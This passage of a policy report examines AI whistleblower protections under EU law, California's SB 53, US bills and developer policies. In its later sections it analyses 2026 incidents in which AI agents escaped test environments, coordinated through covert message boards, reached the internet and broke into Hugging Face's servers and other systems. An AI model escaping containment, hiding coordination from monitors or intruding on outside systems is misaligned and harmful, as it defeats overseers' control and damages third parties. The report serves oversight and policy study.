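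British staff are in a similar position. EU law stopped applying in the United Kingdom on 31 December 2020, almost a year before the deadline for implementing the EU Directive, so Britain never had to implement it. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers dangers to health and safety as well as breaches of legal obligations, including obligations under foreign law. But it sets stricter conditions for disclosures to authorities outside an official list, which consists mainly of British regulators. A researcher in London who writes to the AI Office would probably have to meet those stricter conditions.

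### California's SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI developers more transparent. Three months later, California enacted *SB 53*, which applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

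All employees in California can already report violations of the law, and SB 53 adds to the violations they can report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, lists unreported safety incidents, misleading statements about catastrophic risk and a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. California is ahead of the EU in this respect. If managers skip a test promised in the framework, an employee in San Francisco can report this as a violation of the law.

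Only "covered employees" can report dangers that break no law. The statute defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That might mean a handful of safety specialists, or it might include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can be a critical safety incident. LawAI expects that most people whose work relates to AI safety will qualify, but a court may have to decide. Contractors do not qualify, although developers often hire them to test models.

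A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

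This test is very demanding. The researcher's agent did evade control, and arguably carried out a cyberattack, but exploring one company's server does not endanger 50 lives. The researcher would have to argue that the same weakness could lead to a disaster with a more capable model or a different target. That may well be true, but few engineers would want to risk their job on an estimate of casualties. LawAI points out that New York, by contrast, protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

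Reporting the company for failing to disclose the escape would not work either. An escape counts as a critical safety incident only in narrow circumstances, for example if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout up to the end of November 2026 had clearly met the definition, so the company would probably not have been required to report this one.

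SB 53 has stronger rules on reporting inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees and give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Every quarter, they must share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. This gives warnings a route to the board, which the Code's Measure 8.1 does not provide, and makes it harder for a manager or lawyer to stop them on the way.

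The channel still has weaknesses. The statute requires a "reasonable" process but does not define one, so the company's in-house lawyers could run it. LawAI warns that this may deter staff because those lawyers owe their duty to the company. The statute also does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. A good-faith belief is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore be identified and punished, and have no claim under SB 53.

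In court, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment, whereas the Directive presumes this connection. But the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard in American civil law, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order temporary relief and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so. The judge can also award legal fees to an employee who wins. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so a company with revenue above $500 million has more to fear from a lawsuit.

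| | The Code's indicator | The Directive | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | An example in a voluntary code | National law in the member states; AI Act breaches since August 2026 | State law |
| Who has protection | Anyone with information from work for the signatory | Staff, contractors, shareholders, directors, applicants and former staff, plus relatives and colleagues at risk | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for violations of law only |
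| Subject of the report | Systemic risk, with or without a breach | An actual or very likely breach of EU law | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| Who may receive it | Competent authorities; perhaps the public | The internal channel, national authorities and EU bodies; the public on conditions | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state Attorney General and federal authorities |
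| Feedback | None | Within about three months | Monthly, at large developers |
| Proof of retaliation | No rule | The company must justify its action | The employee shows a link; the company then faces a high standard of proof |

A researcher in San Francisco who tells the AI Office that their employer has broken the AI Act may have only the Code's promise to rely on, although the Code is the weakest of the three texts. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state Attorney General and federal authorities, which do not include the AI Office. California's general whistleblower law covers violations of local, state and federal rules, but not the AI Act. The researcher could send the same information to the Attorney General, but the company might then say that it dismissed them for reporting to the AI Office. A signatory could give staff a claim under contract law by promising in employment contracts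 not to retaliate against anyone who reports to the AI Office.

Neither the Directive nor SB 53 closes the Code's gap on warnings to outside evaluators. But the Directive allows a third party to run a company's internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed an independent evaluator to run its channel, the developer's European staff could report breaches to technical experts without losing protection.

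### Proposals in the US Congress

No U.S. federal statute specifically protects AI workers who warn about safety. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for decades, but only for government employees.

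The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not act, sue in federal court. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and the bill bans contracts that waive these rights, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page. A researcher who saw an agent break into another company's server would have a much easier case under the bill than under SB 53, because they would need to show only a serious danger, not a catastrophe.

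The bill has been with the Senate's health and labour committee since its introduction, although 22 groups wrote a letter supporting it (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals has become law.

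## What developers have published about speaking up

Workers without statutory protection depend on their employer's promises, which most developers do not publish. OpenAI has published a general policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic has published one that covers a single subject. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none by late January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a non-profit project that supports people inside AI companies who want to report a risk. An earlier appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, named Mistral among the companies without a public policy.

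The Code does not oblige signatories to publish their policies on speaking up. An accessible policy is one of the examples in Measure 8.3, and putting it on the company's intranet could make it accessible enough. AIWI campaigns for publication because outsiders cannot otherwise judge whether they can rely on a company's internal channels. Job applicants cannot judge this either unless the policy is published.

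### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish its rules, releasing the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) in October 2024. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), has 13 pages and covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct, which includes breaches of law or company policy, from "AI Safety Concerns", which are good-faith worries that a model or product could cause harm.

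| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to raise it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Who reviews it | Typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| What they decide | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people are deciding on sufficient information |
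| Timing | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, normally an update within 30 days | No deadline; Compliance tells the reporter when the review ends |
| Where it may go next | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance put questions to the reporter without learning who they are.

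OpenAI says that its review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". This is sensible because many safety disputes have no culprit, and engineers would raise fewer doubts if each one put a colleague under investigation. But the reviewers mainly check whether the decision-makers were informed, which is a weak test. If the head of research knew that the simulation had a hole and decided to keep testing, the reviewers could conclude that the right person had made the decision with the right information.

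How a researcher words a report could therefore change what happens to it. "This test is unsafe" raises a safety concern, while "We have not reported a serious incident to the AI Office" alleges a breach of the law. The policy treats such a breach as misconduct, and its misconduct process includes investigators and a 30-day update. An engineer who has just read an alarming log is unlikely to think about this difference.

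### What OpenAI promises people who report

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including those who raise it inside the company. The Code's indicator on retaliation doesn't cover internal reports, only people who go to the authorities. To be protected under OpenAI's policy, a person must reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.

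However, OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some such exclusion, or it could never give a bad review to anyone who had filed a report. But a manager would also cite it first to defend the poor review the researcher received after arguing for a halt to the tests. In the EU, the Directive's reversed burden of proof would still apply if the review followed a protected report.

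OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to outside authorities without telling the company first. It names several American agencies, as well as any governmental body that enforces laws or may lawfully receive reports, which should include the AI Office. An appendix for EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees expressly mentions EU authorities. The appendix also extends protection to former staff, job applicants and shareholders, and repeats the Directive's conditions for disclosing concerns publicly.

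An outside evaluator is not an authority in this sense. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as an example of misconduct, so a worker who takes a concern to an evaluator without permission could be reported for misconduct.

American employees may well be unable to enforce these promises. AIWI notes that internal policies do not create legal rights unless they expressly say so, and that US technology companies' standard contracts let the companies dismiss staff at will. If OpenAI dismissed a researcher in San Francisco for writing to the AI Office, it would clearly breach its own policy, but the researcher might have no claim in court. Companies can also rewrite their policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped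 earlier commitments to pause development.

### Whether lawyers run the channel

AIWI's main objection to the 2024 policy was that OpenAI's legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, controlled the process. The 2026 version gives the central role to Compliance, which manages the Integrity Line and tracks each concern. Under the EU appendix, Compliance is also the "impartial" function that the Directive requires.

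Legal still helps handle reports of legal or policy violations, alongside Compliance, Employee Relations and Security, according to OpenAI's announcement of the new version (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI lists its Chief Compliance Officer and its General Counsel as separate posts, but AIWI found too little detail to tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. OpenAI also has not ruled out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report, so an employee in a US retaliation case might never see what managers and lawyers wrote about them.

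AIWI considers the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published, and found that it wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. The remaining gaps include the lack of any appeal or direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. The policy also omits several requirements of California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but employees cannot tell from the policy.

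A concern that reaches OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may still not lead to any change, because the group only makes recommendations and the company's leadership can act without it. The board's safety committee can reverse a decision, but Compliance decides whether a concern should go to the committee.

### What OpenAI told the EU public

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office. It lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may detect a safety incident, along with automated monitoring and user complaints. This usefully adds to the Code, whose measure on finding incidents omits staff. The summary assigns oversight of systemic risk in the EU to the board of OpenAI Ireland and puts the Legal function in charge of the process for updating the document. It has no section on risk culture and does not mention the Raising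 Concerns Policy.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start fining model providers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, an account of how its practices fit the EU's rules. It covers model testing, security, incident response, outside experts and the labelling of AI-generated content, but does not mention risk culture or staff concerns.

This omission breaks no rule, and OpenAI had more to report on this subject than most of its competitors, since its policy had been public for months. The company may have thought that European readers cared more about cyberattacks and watermarks. But someone who relied on the July account would not learn that the Code covers OpenAI's conduct as an employer.

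### Anthropic's narrower policy, and three companies without one

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but planned to share more soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It has since published rules for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk. Employees and board members can report under these rules, and apparently so can research partners and organisations that evaluate its models. They can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. Anthropic's policies on other misconduct were not public when AIWI reviewed the new rules.

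Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A researcher whose agent had escaped from a test might not know whether the escape breached that policy, and so whether the anonymous channel was the right place to report it. SB 53 requires a broader anonymous channel, so Anthropic may well have one that it has not described publicly.

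Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to train and deploy models and oversees compliance with the framework. As a result, many reports will concern work the officer supervised. To address this, Anthropic promised a route to the board for complaints about the officer's own conduct. This route helps if the officer broke a rule, but it helps less if the officer sees nothing wrong with a decision they approved.

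Much less is public about the other three companies. xAI promises whistleblower protection in its framework, including for reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but has not published the policy itself. Google DeepMind's framework does not cover speaking up. Mistral had not published a framework when SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, compared such documents. The Directive still protects Mistral's staff in France.

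### How a study scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the SaferAI comparison's 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. Three of the criteria concern culture:

- tone from the top, meaning language that shows a strong commitment to managing risk;
- risk culture, meaning a commitment to build one, or components such as risk training and safety drills;
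- speak-up culture, meaning clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees speak up about non-compliance.

A framework scored 0% for a subject it did not mention, 25% for one it covered partially, and 75% for one it covered in substantial detail. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed the results.

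| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |

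Half of the companies scored zero for speaking up. Anthropic scored 90% for its anonymous channel, its route to the board and its promise not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The score applies to the May 2025 text, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

The evidence behind the risk culture scores is quite thin. NVIDIA scored highest, with safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. Anthropic got 50%, largely for regular training in information security. xAI also got 50%, for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI, which is very different from asking whether they are afraid to report a problem.

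The three criteria together account for 2.5% of a company's overall score, and the one on speaking up accounts for about 0.8%. A company could therefore do well in the study's overall ranking, which Anthropic led with 34%, without publishing anything about whistleblowers.

### What a framework's text can show

The study is good evidence of what companies were willing to promise in one kind of document. A promise in a framework matters more than one in a press release, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The study also makes it harder for a company to argue that an anonymous channel or a ban on retaliation is impractical, because it shows that several competitors have committed to both.

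The scores do not measure whether staff dare to speak up. OpenAI scored 25%, partly because Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to non-retaliation in its framework, the only document of the company's that they read. OpenAI had banned retaliation in its separate policy since 2024. xAI, by contrast, scored 75% for a promise that outsiders cannot check. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not keep their commitments, and give the example of xAI releasing Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised in its framework.

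The framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for speaking up because it provides for defined reporting channels, anonymous reports and a prompt response. It scored 0% for risk culture because it contains nothing about matters such as training or drills. G42 may have an excellent reporting line but engineers who have never learned which events to report, or it may train them thoroughly and have left this out of the document. The scores are also consistent with a company where everyone knows the line exists but nobody would risk using it.

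The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about the 90% score. However, a scorer who wanted to flatter G42 would be unlikely to give it a zero on the neighbouring criterion.

### Grades that include a track record

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses practice more directly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies on it. Three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and its reporting culture and track record. For governance and accountability as a whole, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F.

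The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but undermined by the company's "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other suppression of dissent. A study of documents alone would have missed this, which is why a track record is worth including. xAI's F also contrasts with the 75% that its framework earned for speaking up. However, the F covers company structure as well, and the experts chose their own weights.

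The index is limited because much of its information on internal policies comes from the companies themselves. They received a questionnaire with 16 questions on whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, while xAI and Mistral did not. The replies are management's account of its own system, and employees who have tried to use the reporting channels might answer differently.

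### What replaced the old exit contracts

The clearest evidence of pressure on AI staff comes from contracts rather than policies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* cites a May 2024 Vox report that the lifelong non-disparagement terms Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign applied to former OpenAI employees generally. Two months later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements could penalise workers who went to federal regulators, and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

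AI News' *AI pioneers turn whistleblowers demand safeguards* lists the four demands in the *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024. These demands are a fair way to judge what has changed since then.

1. No non-disparagement terms or retaliation over risk-related concerns. OpenAI dropped its demand for lifelong silence and now bans retaliation. Anthropic made its promise about non-disparagement terms in its framework. Meta was still enforcing such an agreement in 2026.

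2. A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer anonymity, but OpenAI's line leads to Compliance and Anthropic's to an executive.

3. Freedom to discuss risks publicly, with protection for trade secrets. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A former researcher could probably say in public that the tests were unsafe, but showing the log would be much riskier.

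4. No retaliation against people who share confidential information after other processes have failed. OpenAI's policy recognises this only in the EU, where the Directive already requires it.

OpenAI has removed the worst terms, which is real progress. The letter called for a way to reach people the company does not employ, but little has changed on that point.

### No figures on use

No developer is known to have published how many safety concerns its staff raise, how many are anonymous, how long a reply takes or how often a report changes a decision. The Code gives anonymous staff surveys as an example of a healthy risk culture, but no results are public and it is unclear which signatories conduct them. AIWI found no performance indicators in OpenAI's policy and no commitment to report to the board, the staff or the public on how the reporting system is used.

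The closest available statistic comes from outside the AI industry. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk to the worker. The figure does not establish this, because most employees try internal channels first and would make up most of the cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

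Large developers should already have some of the missing numbers in the quarterly updates that SB 53 requires. They could publish yearly totals from these without revealing who reported or what the concern was. In a very small safety team, even a total might identify someone, so a company with few reports could give a range instead.

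## What OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the AI Office in 2026

The first real cases under the duty to report serious incidents arose in the summer of 2026. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other organisations' computers, much as the researcher's agent does in the running example. OpenAI formally reported one of these events, an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, to the AI Office. It did not report its agents' activity on RubyGems, a public software registry, and accounts conflict about a case involving a German-language wiki.

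| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 10 July | A team saw early signs in late May; OpenAI connected its agents with the breach on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Yes, date unclear |
| DSEwiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Leaders reportedly knew for weeks before OpenAI spoke publicly | 4 September, from outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
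| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | 11 September, from outside researchers | None by 18 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Summer | Unclear | By September, from Anthropic | Unclear; Anthropic supplied documents voluntarily |

### Eight weeks from the first signs to the disclosure

The fullest account of the Hugging Face breach is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, and on 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

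By 4 July the agents had overloaded the service and caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. But the leaders responsible for this response did not realise that agents had been using the service as a message board, or how much that mattered.

Within days the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Their test required them to break into software, and 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and from 10 July they turned to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

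Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators linked it to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches ran from 20 July, OpenAI had to send its first report by 25 July. Euractiv confirms that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office but doesn't say when, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the report was on time.

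The weeks before 20 July matter more for safety. OpenAI had a system that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but did not run it on these tests. It later found that the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Not monitoring the tests also postponed the Code's reporting deadline, which runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident.

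The events of late May were probably a near miss. An agent had reached the internet against the rules but is not known to have harmed anyone at that point, and the Code does not require a separate report for that. A chief risk officer would still need to know about it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It does not explain in its post what the team wrote down in May, whom the team told, or how far the information went.

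The agents left an unusually candid record in their written reasoning. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Such logs exist even if a nervous engineer leaves a concern out of a ticket, so they make it harder to stay silent about a problem, provided that the company keeps the logs and someone reads them in time.

### Two events that outsiders found

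DSEwiki, an old German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their findings on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI confirmed its role and acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

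In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) puts the number of posts at about 18,000 and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks.

RubyGems is a registry where programmers share software written in the Ruby language. On 11 September independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, partly by looking for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

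Both events left public traces, and outsiders with no access to OpenAI's logs found them. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that Measure 3.5 of the Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums for patterns in how people use a model. A wiki that suddenly fills with agents' messages is such a pattern. The Code offers this only as one possible method, and only for monitoring models after release, so OpenAI didn't break a commitment if it wasn't looking.

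### Did OpenAI report the wiki?

On 7 September the news agencies AFP and Belga reported that the Commission had received a report from OpenAI in the wiki case. Hennis reports the same, citing Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, who said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they intend to take. According to Hennis, the Commission did not say when the report had arrived or which article of the AI Act OpenAI had filed it under.

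Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. For this, it linked to its earlier article on the Commission's warning, which has "not just a tick-box" in its headline. The two versions therefore probably come from the same remarks by the same spokesperson.

Regnier may have been talking about the Hugging Face report while journalists were asking about the wiki. Or OpenAI may have sent the Commission some information about the wiki, which some reporters took for a formal filing. Euractiv's version seems more likely to be right because it is later and treats the three OpenAI events separately. However, the spokesperson's confirmation in that article is about RubyGems, so it does not settle the matter.

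If OpenAI reported the wiki, it went beyond what the law clearly required. Hennis thinks that the Code's recital on incident reports, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, makes such a report less damaging to a company. If OpenAI did not report the wiki, it formally reported only one of the three events, and Euractiv's suggestion that it reads the duty to report rather narrowly looks reasonable. But the event it reported, Hugging Face, was by far the most serious of the three, and a company that read the law sensibly might have reported only that one.

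### Anthropic's incidents, and a similar case at Google

Anthropic's incidents look much like the attack on Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Anthropic made this public itself and later published a report that Fischer and Presta call comprehensive.

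What Anthropic told the AI Office is less clear. Accounts of the Commission's inquiry mention documents that both companies handed over voluntarily, but they mention a formal incident report only from OpenAI. Anthropic may have filed one without publicizing it, or it may have concluded that the Act did not apply to a test or that the harm was too small to require a report.

Google had a similar case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details, which it treated as permitted in the test. Fischer and Presta add that Google told the public almost two months after the event, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment. Google has also signed the Code, so the problem is not limited to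 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which of these events crossed the threshold?

Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face attack reportable but warn that later attacks may not be. They regard OpenAI's disclosure to the European regulators as perhaps more important than its public one. Fischer and Presta cite their article for nearly the opposite view, that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably would not cover the attack. Bastians and Herbosch state unambiguously in their summary that the attack was reportable, but there are real arguments on both sides.

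The case against a duty to report is that the attack may not have caused any of the four harms in Article 3(49). It killed nobody, is not known to have disrupted critical infrastructure, and did no obvious serious damage to property. It might have infringed fundamental rights if the private data concerned identifiable people, though perhaps not on the scale that the Commission's draft guidance requires. The Commission's guidelines also cover cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding.

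The argument that OpenAI had a duty to report relies on those guidelines and on the Code, which OpenAI signed. The agents gained administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers, which clearly seems to be a serious breach. Between 13 and 19 July, they also took full administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This takeover has had much less attention, but it arguably fits the guidelines better because the agents breached the developer's own infrastructure. On that reading, OpenAI would have had something to report even if its agents had never accessed another company's systems.

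The Hugging Face case is unusually easy to classify because the agents got deep into the victim's systems and took private data, and the victim noticed. An agent that enters a small firm's server, reads a few files and leaves might be just as hard to contain, but a lawyer could much more easily argue that nothing reportable had happened.

The wiki falls even more clearly below the threshold. It caused none of the four harms. A dormant website filled with agents' chatter is a nuisance for its owner, but hardly serious damage. Constantin also notes that the event does not fit neatly into the Code's own categories.

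The wiki was nonetheless a valuable warning. OpenAI writes that unauthorised message boards were "at the heart" of the Hugging Face breach, because they let agents share discoveries and continue one another's work. The agents on DSEwiki had done something similar in the spring. If the AI Office had known about this in June, before any of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it could have asked how the company kept them apart. A threshold based on harm tends to exclude this kind of evidence because it appears before the harm does.

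Whether the RubyGems case was reportable depends on what the agents did, which is disputed. If they only fetched public information, there was nothing to report. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, it was a near miss, and if they succeeded, it may have been a reportable breach. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claims, so the question remains open. The Code sets a low standard of proof for a model's involvement in an incident, but that helps little when nobody can establish whether an incident occurred.

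American state laws would not have filled the gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will set a normal deadline of 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta point out that the two states define an incident in essentially the same way as California. The shorter deadline therefore won't apply to events that those definitions exclude.

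### Does the Act apply to a test at all?

The research exclusion gives the companies a broader argument. Under the Act's recital on research, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's provisions should not apply to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" before a model reaches the market or goes into service. A company could also cite the European Commission's own *Scope and objectives* page, which states that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

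Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews in October that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story by Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI incidents. He argued that the legislators never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

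An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from the test and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is persuasive as policy, because a public authority that did not interfere with the laboratory's experiments would still expect to be told if the virus escaped. It is weaker as a reading of the Act. The exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Both are deliberate acts, and OpenAI did not deliberately let its agents into Hugging Face.

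The text gives the Commission some support, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent attacking a real company's servers is in the real world in the ordinary sense. However, the Act's definition of such testing is aimed at planned trials outside a laboratory, and a company can reply that it planned a test in a sealed environment, which then failed to contain the agent.

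An unreleased research model drove the attack. OpenAI says it never intended to release that model, so it is doubtful that OpenAI was its "provider" under the Act. But agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe by then, it had reporting duties for that model, and the argument from the exclusion is much weaker. OpenAI could then have to report the escape for one model but not the other.

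A court might side with either Scannell or the Commission. Scannell probably has the better argument on the wording alone when a model is never released, but the Commission has the better argument about the purpose of the reporting duty.

The Commission's answer also makes reporting harder in practice. If an escape counts only when it affects the EU market, the duty to report depends on where the victim has customers, which the researcher in the running example cannot tell from a log. The legal department has another question to investigate before it reports anything, and a company that would rather not report has another reason to wait. It would be simpler for the AI Office to ask signatories to report every escape that reaches an outside system, and to work out the European connection afterwards.

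### OpenAI's reporting framework and its apology to Australia

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September, it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems behave unexpectedly, in effect defending itself on the grounds that no clear standard existed. It promised a framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world.

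This is largely true of the wiki, since neither the Act nor the Code clearly provides for reporting an event that harms almost nobody but reveals something worrying about a model. It is much less convincing as a general excuse, because the Code that OpenAI signed sets a deadline for reporting serious breaches, and a company that is unsure whether an event qualifies can ask the AI Office.

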